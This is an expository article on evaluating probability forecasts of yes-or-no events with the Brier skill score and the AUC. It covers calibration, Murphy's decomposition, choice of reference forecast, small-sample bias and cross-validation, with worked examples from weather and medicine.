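# The Brier skill score and the AUC for probability forecasts of yes-or-no events, and what leave-one-out cross-validation does to each

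## Probability forecasts of yes-or-no events and how they are tested

A probability forecast of a yes-or-no event is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the chance that the event will happen. Weather services issue such forecasts for rain, and doctors use them for disease and death. In machine learning, a model that produces them is called a probabilistic binary classifier. "Binary" means that each case has two possible outcomes, an event (coded as 1) or a non-event (coded as 0). The model takes measurements of a case, such as air pressure or a patient's age, and returns a probability. Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for this task, adds up weighted measurements and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1.

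Analysts commonly judge these models by the Brier skill score and the AUC. The Brier skill score measures how much closer the probabilities come to the outcomes than a very simple forecast does, and the AUC measures how well the model ranks events above non-events. Both need a set of forecasts with known outcomes. When data are scarce, analysts often produce that set by leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the model repeatedly, leaving out a different case each time.

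### A probability is not yet a decision

*What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?* (Marsh, 2007), a note for the US National Weather Service, explains that a 30% chance of showers on Tuesday means a 30% chance that at least 0.01 inch of rain will fall at a particular point during the stated period. The event must be defined this precisely so that people can tell afterwards whether it happened. Neither a dry Tuesday nor a wet one proves the forecast wrong, so the forecaster can be judged only over a long run of forecasts and outcomes.

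Whether to carry an umbrella on Tuesday is a separate question, and scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, from the manual of a widely used machine-learning library, draws the line in just this place. Turning a probability into a yes or a no takes a cutoff, and the cutoff depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose that acting brings a benefit $B$ if the event happens and does harm $H$ if it doesn't. With a probability $p$ of the event, acting pays on average when $pB > (1-p)H$, which rearranges to

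$$p > \frac{H}{B+H}.$$

If getting soaked is four times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing ($B=4$ and $H=1$), the cutoff is 20%, so a 30% chance of rain is enough to justify taking an umbrella.

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) apply the same reasoning to ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Doctors often use a cutoff of 10% for advanced surgery, which means accepting nine unnecessary operations for each needed one. Clinicians from different countries gave cutoffs from 5% (nineteen unnecessary operations for each needed one) to 40% (three for every two). All of them could use the same probabilities, which is a good reason to test the probabilities themselves rather than the yes-or-no predictions that one cutoff produces.

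### Base rate, calibration and discrimination

The base rate is the share of cases that are events, either in the population or in the sample at hand. The distinction matters because the two can be far apart in small samples. If 25% of a population are events, a random sample of 20 cases will contain five events on average, but about one such sample in eleven will contain two or fewer. A base-rate forecast, which meteorologists call climatology, gives every case the base rate as its probability. Because it takes no skill, it is a natural baseline for judging other forecasts.

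Calibration is agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) write that among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, 10 in 100 should have or develop the event. Meteorologists call this reliability, which Zhu and Ebert describe as the degree to which a user can take the probabilities at face value. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events from non-events, regardless of the actual probabilities.

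A forecast can have either one without the other. Imagine a town where it rains on 3 days out of 10.

- Forecaster A announces 30% every single day. Calibration is perfect, since it does rain on 30% of the days with that forecast. Discrimination is nil, since wet days and dry days get the same number.
- Forecaster B announces 4% before every wet day and 2% before every dry one. Discrimination is perfect. Calibration is dreadful: the average forecast is 2.6% in a town with a base rate of 30%, and every one of the "4%" days turns out wet.

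Forecaster A's method is the base-rate forecast. *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, the user guide of the European weather centre ECMWF, also gives it as the example of a system with no ability to discriminate. Forecaster B illustrates a point from *Forecast verification*, a guide by the JWGFVR, an international working group of meteorologists, that forecasts can separate one type of outcome from another even when they are wrong. B's forecasts are also easier to repair, because anyone who has kept a record of them can read "4%" as "rain" and "2%" as "dry". Relabeling can't improve A's forecasts, because A always gives the same probability.

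Real models with nearly equal AUCs can lead to very different treatment decisions. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) cite a test on 2 million British patients of two models for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The models discriminated about equally well, with an AUC of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham (0.5 is no discrimination and 1 is perfect). But QRISK2 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk, a difference the AUC does not measure. At the usual cutoff of 20%, doctors using QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and those using NICE Framingham would select 206.

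### Why the fitting data give too good a score

Testing a model on the cases used to fit it is easy but can overstate how well it will predict new ones. In the extreme case, described in scikit-learn's *Cross-validation*, a model that merely repeats the outcomes of the cases it was built from would score perfectly on them and be useless for any others. Ordinary models have a milder form of this problem, because fitting picks the weights that best suit the sample, which contains both real patterns and chance ones that will not recur in new cases. Statisticians call a model overfitted when it matches the chance patterns so closely that it does markedly worse on new data. The usual symptoms are weaker discrimination and probabilities that are too extreme, meaning too high for high-risk cases and too low for low-risk cases.

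*Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) defines the standard terms. Apparent performance is a model's score on the data used to fit it, true performance is its score in the population of interest, and optimism is the difference between the two.

In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) measured how much the AUC is inflated when a model is scored on the same patients it was fitted to. They used data on 20,207 patients from the CRASH-2 clinical trial, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days of an injury. Their logistic regression had four clinical predictors and ten columns of random noise. Fitted to all the patients, it had an AUC of 0.815. They then drew subsets of between 200 and 10,000 patients, fitted the model to each one and scored it on the same patients. In the small subsets, where the fourteen predictors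 could fit many chance patterns, the apparent AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was on average well above 0.815. In the very large subsets, this optimism had almost vanished.

One remedy is to hold some cases back for testing, but with a small sample this leaves too few cases for both fitting and testing. When Collins and colleagues split 200 patients 70:30, they had 140 for fitting and 60 for testing, and at a death rate of 15% those 60 would include about nine deaths. The test scores were too low, because 140 patients made a worse model than 200 would have, and they varied considerably from one split to the next.

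### K-fold and leave-one-out cross-validation

Cross-validation uses every case for both fitting and testing, without testing any model on a case that helped to fit it. The k-fold form works as follows.

1. Shuffle the $n$ cases and deal them into $k$ groups, or folds, of about equal size. Five and ten are the usual choices for $k$.
2. Set the first fold aside and fit the model to the other $k-1$ folds.
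3. Use this temporary model to forecast the cases in the fold set aside.
4. Do the same for each of the other folds, so that every case ends up with one forecast from a model fitted without it.
5. Compute the score from these held-out forecasts.

The analyst fits the final model to all $n$ cases and discards the temporary models. Step 2 must include everything that went into building the model. If the analyst used the data to choose the predictors, each round must repeat that choice without the held-out case. Otherwise, the held-out cases will have influenced the models tested on them.

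Step 5 can be done in two ways. One can compute a score in each fold and take the mean, which gives an averaged estimate, or compute a single score from all $n$ held-out forecasts, which gives a pooled estimate. If the score is itself a mean over single cases, as the Brier score is, the two estimates are equal when the folds are the same size. For the AUC they generally differ, because the AUC compares cases with one another, and pooling makes it compare forecasts from different temporary models.

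Leave-one-out cross-validation is k-fold with $k=n$, so each fold is a single case. With 20 cases, the analyst fits the model 20 times, each time to 19 of them, and forecasts the one left out. This takes a long time if the model is slow to fit, but some models allow a shortcut. EPFL's course page *Why one split is not enough* shows how to get the leave-one-out squared error of a linear model fitted by least squares from one ordinary fit. The analyst divides the gap between each case's outcome and its fitted value by $1-h$, squares the result, and averages over all the cases. The number $h$ differs from case to case and measures how strongly a case's own outcome affects its fitted value. A strong effect brings the fitted value closer to the outcome than a forecast made without that case would be, and dividing by $1-h$ corrects for this. Logistic regression has no exact equivalent, though approximations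 exist.

When cases are few, leave-one-out cross-validation has the advantage of fitting each model to all but one of them. With a sample of 50, each model is fitted to 49 cases, against 40 in five-fold cross-validation. Leave-one-out also has only one possible set of folds, so two people with the same data and the same fitting method will get the same answer. Five-fold results change with the random split, so careful analysts repeat the whole procedure many times and average the results. Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues (2023), in *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias*, used 40 repetitions.

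Cross-validation can also produce folds that contain only one outcome, and such a fold has no AUC because it has no pairs of an event and a non-event to rank. If 20 cases, five of them events, are dealt at random into five folds of four, at least one fold will have no event about 93% of the time. Stratification, which spreads the events evenly across the folds, prevents this with five events but not with four. In leave-one-out, each fold is a single case, so the analyst pools all $n$ held-out forecasts and computes one AUC from them. Every fitting set also contains an event, unless there was only one to begin with. Pooling can push the AUC far below its true value, but at first sight leave-one-out seems well suited to small samples. Geroldinger and colleagues found it still in wide use, and at the time of their study an approximation to it was the only cross-validation built into the logistic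 regression procedure of SAS, a major statistics package.

### What the estimate should match

To judge whether an estimate is too low, we need to define what it estimates. The natural target is the score that the model fitted to all $n$ cases would get on a very large sample of new cases from the same population. Such a sample isn't available in practice, but it is easy to simulate. Geroldinger and colleagues generated 1,000 small data sets for each of twelve scenarios, fitted their models to each data set, and treated the score on 100,000 new cases as the true score.

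Let $d$ be the estimate minus the target for one data set. The bias is the mean of $d$ over many data sets. Random error is the scatter of $d$ around that mean, and its standard deviation $s$ is the usual measure of it. The two combine into the root mean squared difference,

$$\sqrt{\text{bias}^2+s^2}.$$

Suppose the estimated AUC is on average 0.05 too low and its random error has a standard deviation of 0.10. The root mean squared difference is then about 0.11, and most of it is random error. A larger sample reduces the random error, as do more shuffles in k-fold cross-validation. More shuffles do not reduce the bias, and they can make a biased estimate look more trustworthy than it is.

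Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, distinguish the error of the model in hand, which one would hope cross-validation estimates, from the average error of models that the same fitting method would produce from other samples of the same size. For ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, they proved that once the predictor values are fixed, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the true error of the model in hand. A sample that happens to yield a better model than usual does not tend to yield a better cross-validation score. The score is closer to a measure of the fitting method's quality. The distinction does not affect bias, because averaging over many samples turns the first kind of error into the second, but it does mean that some of the random error in cross-validation is unrelated to how the folds are drawn.

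Leave-one-out should have little bias, at least for scores that average over single cases, because $n-1$ is as close to $n$ as a fitting set can get. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, conclude that it also has the smallest variance of any k-fold scheme, provided that a larger fitting set does not itself make the estimate more variable. Exceptions can be constructed, but they regard this condition as normal for well-behaved models. They show that the textbook argument for a larger random error, repeated on the EPFL page, is misleading. According to that argument, the $n$ temporary models share almost all their data, so their errors are strongly correlated, and averaging correlated errors removes less of the scatter. The overlap does make the errors correlated, but to a first approximation the correlations add up to the same total for every number of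 folds. The remaining noise comes from the random split, and leave-one-out has none. In their simulation with 250 cases, the variance of the estimated Brier score fell steadily from two folds to five, to ten, and to leave-one-out.

That result holds for scores that average over single cases. The AUC averages over pairs of an event and a non-event, and a fold of one case contains no pair.

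## The Brier score and the Brier skill score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities $p_i$ and the outcomes $y_i$, which are 1 or 0:

$$BS=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of a 30% chance of rain scores 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry. A forecast of 0% or 100% scores 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

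Brier (1950), working at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. His version summed the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it is twice today's score, and values in old papers may be as high as 2. For his example of ten real rain forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions, the score was 0.19, or 0.095 on the modern scale.

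### Why the true probability scores best

Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not game. He complained that under many older systems a forecaster could score better by "hedging" than by writing down what he actually expected.

Let $r$ be the true probability of the event and $p$ the forecast. The forecast costs $(1-p)^2$ with probability $r$ and $p^2$ with probability $1-r$, so its expected score is

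$$r(1-p)^2+(1-r)p^2 = p^2-2pr+r = r(1-r)+(p-r)^2.$$

The forecaster cannot change $r(1-r)$. The other term is zero when $p=r$ and positive otherwise, so a forecast that is off by $e$ scores $e^2$ worse, on average, than the true probability would. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper, meaning that the true probability has a better expected score than any other forecast. Forecasters rarely know $r$, but the same algebra works with their own belief in its place, so they can expect the best score by stating what they believe.

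The linear score, which averages the absolute differences instead of their squares, lacks this property. Jolliffe and Stephenson discuss it in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*. If the chance of rain is 30%, an honest forecast has an expected linear score of $0.3\times0.7+0.7\times0.3=0.42$, but a forecast of 0% has a better one, 0.3. A forecaster judged this way should always round to 0% or 100%.

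Squaring gives small errors little weight, so being off by 10 percentage points adds only 0.01 to the score. It also penalizes errors in either direction equally, which can produce odd rankings near 0 and 1. *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* (Hoessly, 2025) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 10%. A forecast of 0% has an expected score of 0.1 and a forecast of 25% has one of 0.1125, so the forecast that calls the event impossible scores better, although most people would probably prefer the forecast of 25%.

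### From the Brier score to the skill score

A Brier score means little until one knows how common the events are. Let $q$ be the base rate in the sample. The base-rate forecast costs $(1-q)^2$ for each event and $q^2$ for each non-event, so its score is

$$q(1-q)^2+(1-q)q^2=q(1-q).$$

Forecasting the base rate for every case gives an expected Brier score of 0.25 when half the cases are events, 0.09 when a tenth are, and 0.0099 when one in a hundred is. For a disease that affects 1% of patients, someone with no medical knowledge can therefore score about 0.01 by giving every patient a 1% probability.

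The Brier skill score compares the model with such a reference forecast:

$$BSS=1-\frac{BS}{BS_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad BSS=1-\frac{BS}{q(1-q)}$$

when the reference is the sample's base rate. It is 1 if every forecast was 0% or 100% and right, 0 if the model did no better than the reference, and negative if it did worse. Brier's ten forecasts have a skill score of $1-0.095/0.21$, or about 0.55. In the town where it rains on 3 days out of 10, forecaster A, who announces 30% every day, has a skill score of exactly 0. Forecaster B, who says 4% before wet days and 2% before dry ones, has a Brier score of 0.277 and a skill score of −0.32.

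Hoessly's simulations show why the comparison with a base rate helps. Hoessly fitted one model of osteoporosis and one of smoking to data from a US health survey, treated their outputs as the true probabilities, and drew random outcomes from them. About 7% of the people had osteoporosis and 26% smoked. Perfect forecasts of smoking had a median Brier score of 0.168, much worse than the 0.064 for osteoporosis forecasts that were 10 percentage points too high. But base-rate forecasts would score about 0.194 for smoking and 0.065 for osteoporosis, so the perfect forecasts have a skill of about 0.13 and the biased ones barely more than zero.

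### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Suppose that a model uses only a few different probabilities. It gives the probability $P_k$ to $n_k$ cases, and a share $f_k$ of those cases turn out to be events. Within this group the forecast is constant, so the earlier algebra applies with $f_k$ in place of $r$, and the group's mean score is $f_k(1-f_k)+(P_k-f_k)^2$. Averaged over the groups, $f_k(1-f_k)$ equals $q(1-q)$ minus the spread of the $f_k$ around $q$. Hence

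$$BS=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(P_k-f_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(f_k-q)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{q(1-q)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

The reliability term has a confusing name, because it measures miscalibration and is best at zero. Resolution measures how much the event shares of the groups differ from the base rate, and more of it is better. Uncertainty is the score of the base-rate forecast. Dividing by it gives

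$$BSS=\frac{\text{resolution}-\text{reliability}}{\text{uncertainty}},$$

the form in which Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, present the skill score before applying it to forecasts of strong wind and heavy rain a few hours ahead. A model beats the base-rate forecast only if its resolution is larger than its reliability term.

In an example with ten cases, the model gives five a probability of 0.8, and three of those are events. It gives the other five a probability of 0.2, and one of those is an event. The base rate is therefore 0.4.

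| Forecast | Cases | Events | Event share | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | $0.5\times(0.8-0.6)^2=0.02$ | $0.5\times(0.6-0.4)^2=0.02$ |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | $0.5\times(0.2-0.2)^2=0$ | $0.5\times(0.2-0.4)^2=0.02$ |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Uncertainty is $0.4\times0.6=0.24$, so the Brier score is $0.02-0.04+0.24=0.22$. Averaging the squared errors directly gives the same result. The seven forecasts on the right side of 0.5 each have a squared error of 0.04, and the three on the wrong side each have a squared error of 0.64, so the mean is 0.22. The skill score is $1-0.22/0.24=0.083$.

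Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the terms a more concrete meaning. If we replace each forecast with the event share of its group, 0.8 becomes 0.6 and 0.2 stays the same. These recalibrated forecasts have a Brier score of 0.20. Reliability is the improvement from the original forecasts to the recalibrated ones ($0.22-0.20$), and resolution is the improvement from the base-rate forecast to the recalibrated ones ($0.24-0.20$). Forecaster B's resolution equals the uncertainty, 0.21, so B's whole Brier score of 0.277 is reliability, and recalibrating the forecasts would reduce it to zero.

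With ten cases, though, these terms are mostly noise. Even if a forecaster's 80% forecasts are perfectly calibrated, three or fewer events will occur in five cases about 26% of the time. If both the 0.8 and the 0.2 in the example were exactly right, the reliability term would average 0.032 over many such samples, more than the 0.02 found here. According to *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, the standard formulas overestimate reliability, underestimate uncertainty, and can either overestimate or underestimate resolution, and no unbiased decomposition exists. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives formulas for the random error of each term.

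Models that give every case a different probability pose a further difficulty. Each group then contains one case, so its event share is 0 or 1 and the reliability term equals the entire Brier score. The usual solution is to put similar forecasts into bins, but the reliability term then depends on the method used, while the Brier score does not. Siegert took 27 years of forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the previous one, which had a Brier score of 0.139. Sorting them into five bins gave a reliability term of 0.022, and recalibrating them with a logistic curve gave 0.010.

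### Why a perfect forecaster scores below 1

Suppose a forecaster knows the true probability of every case. The expected Brier score is then the mean of $r(1-r)$, and in a large sample this equals $q(1-q)$ minus the variance of $r$. The skill score is therefore

$$BSS_{\text{perfect}}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(r)}{q(1-q)},$$

a result that Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, also derives, on the way to reading the score as an average over decision thresholds. It reaches 1 only if every true probability is 0 or 1, in other words if nothing is uncertain.

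Hoessly simulated 5,000 samples of 300 cases each, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a forecaster who knew them all. The median Brier score was 0.167, which corresponds to a skill score of about a third, and 95% of the samples had Brier scores between 0.144 and 0.19. In other populations, the skill score of such a forecaster can be even lower.

| True probabilities | Base rate | Perfect forecaster's Brier score | Perfect forecaster's skill |
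|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 50% | 0.167 | 0.33 |
| Clustered around 0.5 (standard deviation 0.22) | 50% | 0.200 | 0.20 |
| More tightly clustered (standard deviation 0.15) | 50% | 0.227 | 0.09 |
| Hoessly's osteoporosis model | 7% | 0.054 | 0.16 |
| Hoessly's smoking model | 26% | 0.168 | 0.13 |

The skill score adjusts for how common events are but not for how predictable they are, so comparing it across populations is still risky. The first three populations have the same base rate, but a perfect forecaster's skill ranges from 0.33 to 0.09. When Hoessly added random errors of up to 20 points to the forecasts for the first population, their median Brier score was 0.179, a skill of about 0.28, which is higher than the 0.20 that perfect forecasts get for the second population. On a single set of cases with one reference forecast, the skill score always ranks models in the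 same order as the Brier score, since the two then differ only in scale.

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects to the scale for this reason. A skill of 0.3 sounds like 30% of the attainable skill, but it may be nearly all of it. He would prefer a scale on which the best attainable probability forecast has a skill of 1, but concedes that nobody knows that forecast's score in practice.

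Hoessly's list of five common misconceptions covers much of this ground.

1. *A Brier score of 0 means a perfect model.* Even the true probabilities can't score 0 if any case is uncertain. With real data, a 0 is more likely to be a sign of overfitting or a mistake.
2. *The model with the lower score is better.* This is a fair inference for two models tested on the same large set of cases. It can fail across data sets, as with osteoporosis and smoking, and in small samples the worse model can win by luck.
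3. *A low score means good calibration.* In one simulation Hoessly raised every true probability by 0.1, and in another raised or lowered each at random by the same amount. Both sets of forecasts had a median score of 0.176, although the first overpredicted the event rate by almost 10 points and the second got it right on average.
4. *A score near $q(1-q)$ means a useless model.* The true probabilities may simply lie close together.
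5. *No reasonable model scores worse than $q(1-q)$.* In samples of 300 with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, perfect forecasts did so about 6% of the time.

The fourth point does not excuse every weak model. A well-calibrated model has a skill of about $\operatorname{Var}(p)/[q(1-q)]$, where $\operatorname{Var}(p)$ is the variance of its forecasts. If the forecasts stay close to the base rate and the skill is small, the event may be hard to predict from the available measurements. But if the skill is near zero even though the forecasts range widely, the model is probably poorly calibrated.

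### Choosing the reference forecast

The sample's base rate is a convenient reference, but no forecaster knows it in advance. Brier suggested normally using a long-run rate instead. If rain usually falls on 20% of occasions, always saying 20% in his ten cases scores 0.22 on the modern scale, against 0.21 for always saying 30%, the sample's base rate. With the long-run rate as the reference, the skill of his forecasts rises slightly, from 0.55 to 0.57. Brier thought that a forecaster who recognizes an unusually wet spell deserves some credit, even if they can't tell its wet days from its dry ones. Using the spell's own base rate as the reference removes that credit.

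The choice matters much more when the cases come from groups with different base rates. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined a planet with two islands where forecasting is impossible. The event was a temperature above zero. For each day, they drew the weather at random from the island's climate and made a forecast from 100 more random draws from the same climate. They pooled the islands and used the overall base rate of 50% as the reference. The skill score rose as the two climates moved apart. With mean temperatures one standard deviation above and below zero, the islands have base rates of 84% and 16%, and the worthless forecasts get a skill score of about 0.46 only because they differ between the islands.

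Whether that 0.46 is real skill depends on what the user already knows. Someone who doesn't know which island a case comes from would learn a lot from the forecasts, but an islander would learn nothing. For the islander, the right reference is the island's own base rate, which gives a skill of zero. Seasons raise the same problem, because a model that captures only the difference between winter and summer will show skill against a year-round base rate. Another solution from Hamill and Juras is to change the event, for instance to a temperature above the island's own median, so that the base rate is the same everywhere.

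When each group has its own reference, dividing the model's total score by the references' total score gives more weight to groups in which $q(1-q)$ is large. In a second experiment by Hamill and Juras, the forecasts had no skill on one island, where the event rate was 2.3%, and were good on another, where the event rate rose to 26%. At 26%, the second island counts more than eight times as much as the first. Averaging the two islands' skill scores instead gives them equal weight, but this is unreliable in small groups, where $q(1-q)$ may be close to zero and a single case can change the result greatly.

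Weather also tends to persist, so a forecast based on current conditions can be harder to beat than the base rate. Meteorologists call a forecast of no change "persistence". *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* (Murphy, 1992) considers both kinds of reference and mixtures of them. Siegert regards a constant base rate as often a poor choice when the data contain trends or seasons. For forecasts of the European summer temperature itself, scored with a relative of the Brier score for numerical quantities, he found a skill of 0.36 against the long-run distribution of temperatures and 0.23 against a forecast based on the previous summer. The skill was higher against the long-run distribution because summers were getting warmer and that distribution doesn't account for the trend.

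The reference can also be another model, which is useful when deciding whether to replace that model. Suppose the base-rate forecast has a Brier score of 0.21, the old model 0.18 and the new one 0.17. The new model's skill is 0.19 against the base rate and only 0.06 against the old model. Both numbers are correct, but neither means much unless the analyst states the reference.

Some meteorologists have worried that the base rate is too hard to beat. Always forecasting 50% takes no more skill than always forecasting 30%, yet in a town with a base rate of 30% it has an expected skill score of −0.19. In 2004 Simon Mason objected to such negative values because forecasts with some skill can also score below zero. As Jolliffe and Stephenson explain, he proposed a reference that depends on the forecasts themselves, so that unskilled forecasts would not score below zero, but then a positive score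 no longer implies skill. They also proved that no proper score that is a mean over separate cases can give all constant forecasts the same expected value. The Brier score, for example, gives a constant forecast $c$ an expected score of $q(1-q)+(c-q)^2$, where $q$ is the population's base rate, and this depends on $c$. Jolliffe and Stephenson would keep the score proper and require a model to beat the best unskilled forecast available. That seems right, since nobody should take a model's probabilities at face value if it loses to a constant forecast.

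Hamill and Juras recommend checking whether a skill score's calculation gives zero for the base-rate forecast before trusting the score.

### The skill score on a small test set

*Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score* (Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino, 2008) shows that when a finished model is tested on a fixed set of cases not used to fit it, the Brier score is an unbiased estimate of the model's true score, but the skill score with a base-rate reference is biased.

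Part of the bias comes from the reference, because the sample's own base rate fits the sample better than any other constant, including the population's base rate. On average, $q(1-q)$ is $1-1/n$ times its population value, or 5% lower with 20 cases. A forecaster who always states the population's base rate therefore never scores above zero, and scores about $-1/n$ on average once the sample is reasonably large.

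The rest comes from dividing by a random number. Wheatcroft illustrates this with two equally accurate forecasts of a quantity, each with independent, normally distributed errors. The true skill of one relative to the other is zero. The expected skill score is

$$1-\frac{n}{n-2},$$

which is −0.25 with ten cases and −0.02 with a hundred. He found a bias in simulated Brier skill scores too, but none in the plain difference between the two Brier scores, and recommends reporting that difference instead. A second model's errors are a much noisier divisor than $q(1-q)$, so his example exaggerates the problem for a base-rate reference, unless events are so rare that the sample may contain only one or two.

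Jolliffe and Stephenson, correcting a claim of Mason's, point out that because of the division by $q(1-q)$, the skill score with the sample's base rate as reference is proper only in the limit of large samples. If 20 cases each have a 25% chance of being an event, the divisor is small in samples with very few events, so errors in those samples weigh more, and low forecasts do well in them. The forecast with the best expected skill is therefore about 22%, not 25% (leaving out the rare samples with no events, for which the skill score is undefined). The gain in expected skill from forecasting 22% is tiny, and it disappears if the reference comes from separate data.

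Random error is a much bigger problem than any of this. In the ten-case example, the model's Brier score is 0.02 better than the base-rate forecast's, but the standard error of that difference, computed from its scatter over the ten cases, is 0.10. Ten cases are therefore too few to show whether the model is very good or worse than the base-rate forecast. If the scatter stayed the same, reducing the standard error to 0.01, half the difference, would take about 1,000 cases.

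Skill is even harder to establish for rare events, because most of the information is in a few cases. Bradley and colleagues found that a few hundred pairs of forecasts and outcomes are needed to establish that a forecast of an infrequent event has any skill. Their formulas give error bars for both scores, and Mason (2008) prefers such intervals to p-values for judging probability forecasts. He also warns that a confidence interval cannot reveal a bias that arises because the test cases were not truly separate from the data used to build the model, which is a particular concern with cross-validation.

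## The area under the ROC curve

The Brier score compares each forecast with its own outcome, while the AUC compares the forecasts with one another. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen event has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting half:

$$AUC=P(s_1>s_0)+\tfrac12P(s_1=s_0),$$

where $s_1$ is the event's forecast and $s_0$ the non-event's. If a model has an AUC of 0.75 and no ties, the event has the higher forecast in three out of four such pairs. The letters stand for "area under the curve", and the curve is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, a graph that goes back to work on radar receivers.

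### From cutoffs to pairs

Cases with forecasts above a cutoff are predicted events, and the rest are predicted non-events. The true positive rate is the share of events with forecasts above the cutoff, and the false positive rate is the share of non-events with forecasts above it. Doctors call the true positive rate sensitivity, and meteorologists call it the hit rate.

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis for every possible cutoff. A cutoff above the highest forecast gives the point (0, 0), because no forecast exceeds it. As the cutoff falls, the curve climbs towards (1, 1), where every case counts as a predicted event. If the forecasts separate the outcomes well, the curve rises steeply before it moves far to the right, so the area under it is large. The area combines all the cutoffs into one number, but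 the statistician David Hand objects to how it weights them.

The ten cases used earlier to split the Brier score can also show how the AUC is calculated. Of the four events, three have a forecast of 0.8 and one has 0.2. Of the six non-events, two have 0.8 and four have 0.2. Any cutoff between 0.2 and 0.8 gives a true positive rate of 3/4 and a false positive rate of 2/6, so the curve is a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.33, 0.75) and another from there to (1, 1). The areas under the two lines are 0.125 and 0.583, so the AUC is 0.708.

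Counting pairs gives the same answer. Four events and six non-events make 24 pairs:

| | 2 non-events at 0.8 | 4 non-events at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **3 events at 0.8** | 6 tied | 12 right |
| **1 event at 0.2** | 2 wrong | 4 tied |

With half credit for the ten ties, the AUC is $(12+5)/24=17/24$, or 0.708.

The two methods must agree because the square that contains the curve can be divided into a grid with one cell for each pair. The grid has a row for each event and a column for each non-event. As the cutoff falls, the curve goes up one row each time the cutoff passes an event and right one column each time it passes a non-event. While the curve crosses a non-event's column, its height is the number of events with higher forecasts than that non-event. The cells below the curve are therefore the correctly ranked pairs. If several events and non-events share a forecast, the cutoff passes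 them all at once, and the curve runs diagonally across the block of cells that contains their pairs. Half of the block lies below the line, so each tie counts half.

A user can reach any point on the straight line, on average, by choosing at random among tied cases. *ICare-DT* (2026), a paper on forecasting for intensive-care patients, uses this in a proof. In the example, a user who wants a false positive rate of about 1/6 can act on a random half of the cases with a forecast of 0.8. On average, that half contains 3/8 of the events and 1/6 of the non-events, which is the midpoint of the first line.

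Bamber (1975), in *The area above the ordinal dominance graph*, showed that the area is equivalent to the Mann–Whitney statistic, which statisticians use to test whether values in one group tend to be larger than in another. The statistic is the count of correctly ranked pairs (17 in the example), and dividing it by the number of pairs gives the AUC. It can be computed without drawing a curve or listing any pairs. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, rank all $n$ forecasts from lowest to highest, give tied forecasts their average rank, and use

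$$AUC=\frac{\bar R_1-\bar R_0}{n}+\frac12,$$

where $\bar R_1$ and $\bar R_0$ are the average ranks of the events and the non-events. In the example the five forecasts of 0.2 share rank 3 and the five of 0.8 share rank 8. The events average 6.75 and the non-events 4.67, so the AUC is again 0.708.

*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) made the pairwise interpretation of the AUC familiar in medicine. In its example, a reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The 51 abnormal and 58 normal scans make 2,958 pairs. The reader ranked 2,487 of them correctly and 161 wrongly, and the other 310 were ties, so the AUC was 0.893. This estimates how often the reader would pick out the abnormal scan if shown one of each kind side by side.

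A coarse scale tends to lower the AUC, because some pairs that a finer scale would rank correctly become ties. Hanley and McNeil fitted a smooth curve to the same ratings, assuming that the reader's underlying suspicion varied continuously, and got an area of 0.911.

### Changes that preserve the order

The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it contains no information about calibration. Halving or squaring every forecast leaves it unchanged. In the ten-case example, changing 0.8 to 0.99 and 0.2 to 0.01 leaves the AUC at 17/24 but raises the Brier score from 0.22 to 0.29, well above the 0.24 of the base-rate forecast.

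*Design-based causal inference for ROC curves* (2026) states that the ROC curve stays the same when all forecasts undergo the same strictly increasing transformation. The curve can change if the transformation differs between forecasts or is not strictly increasing.

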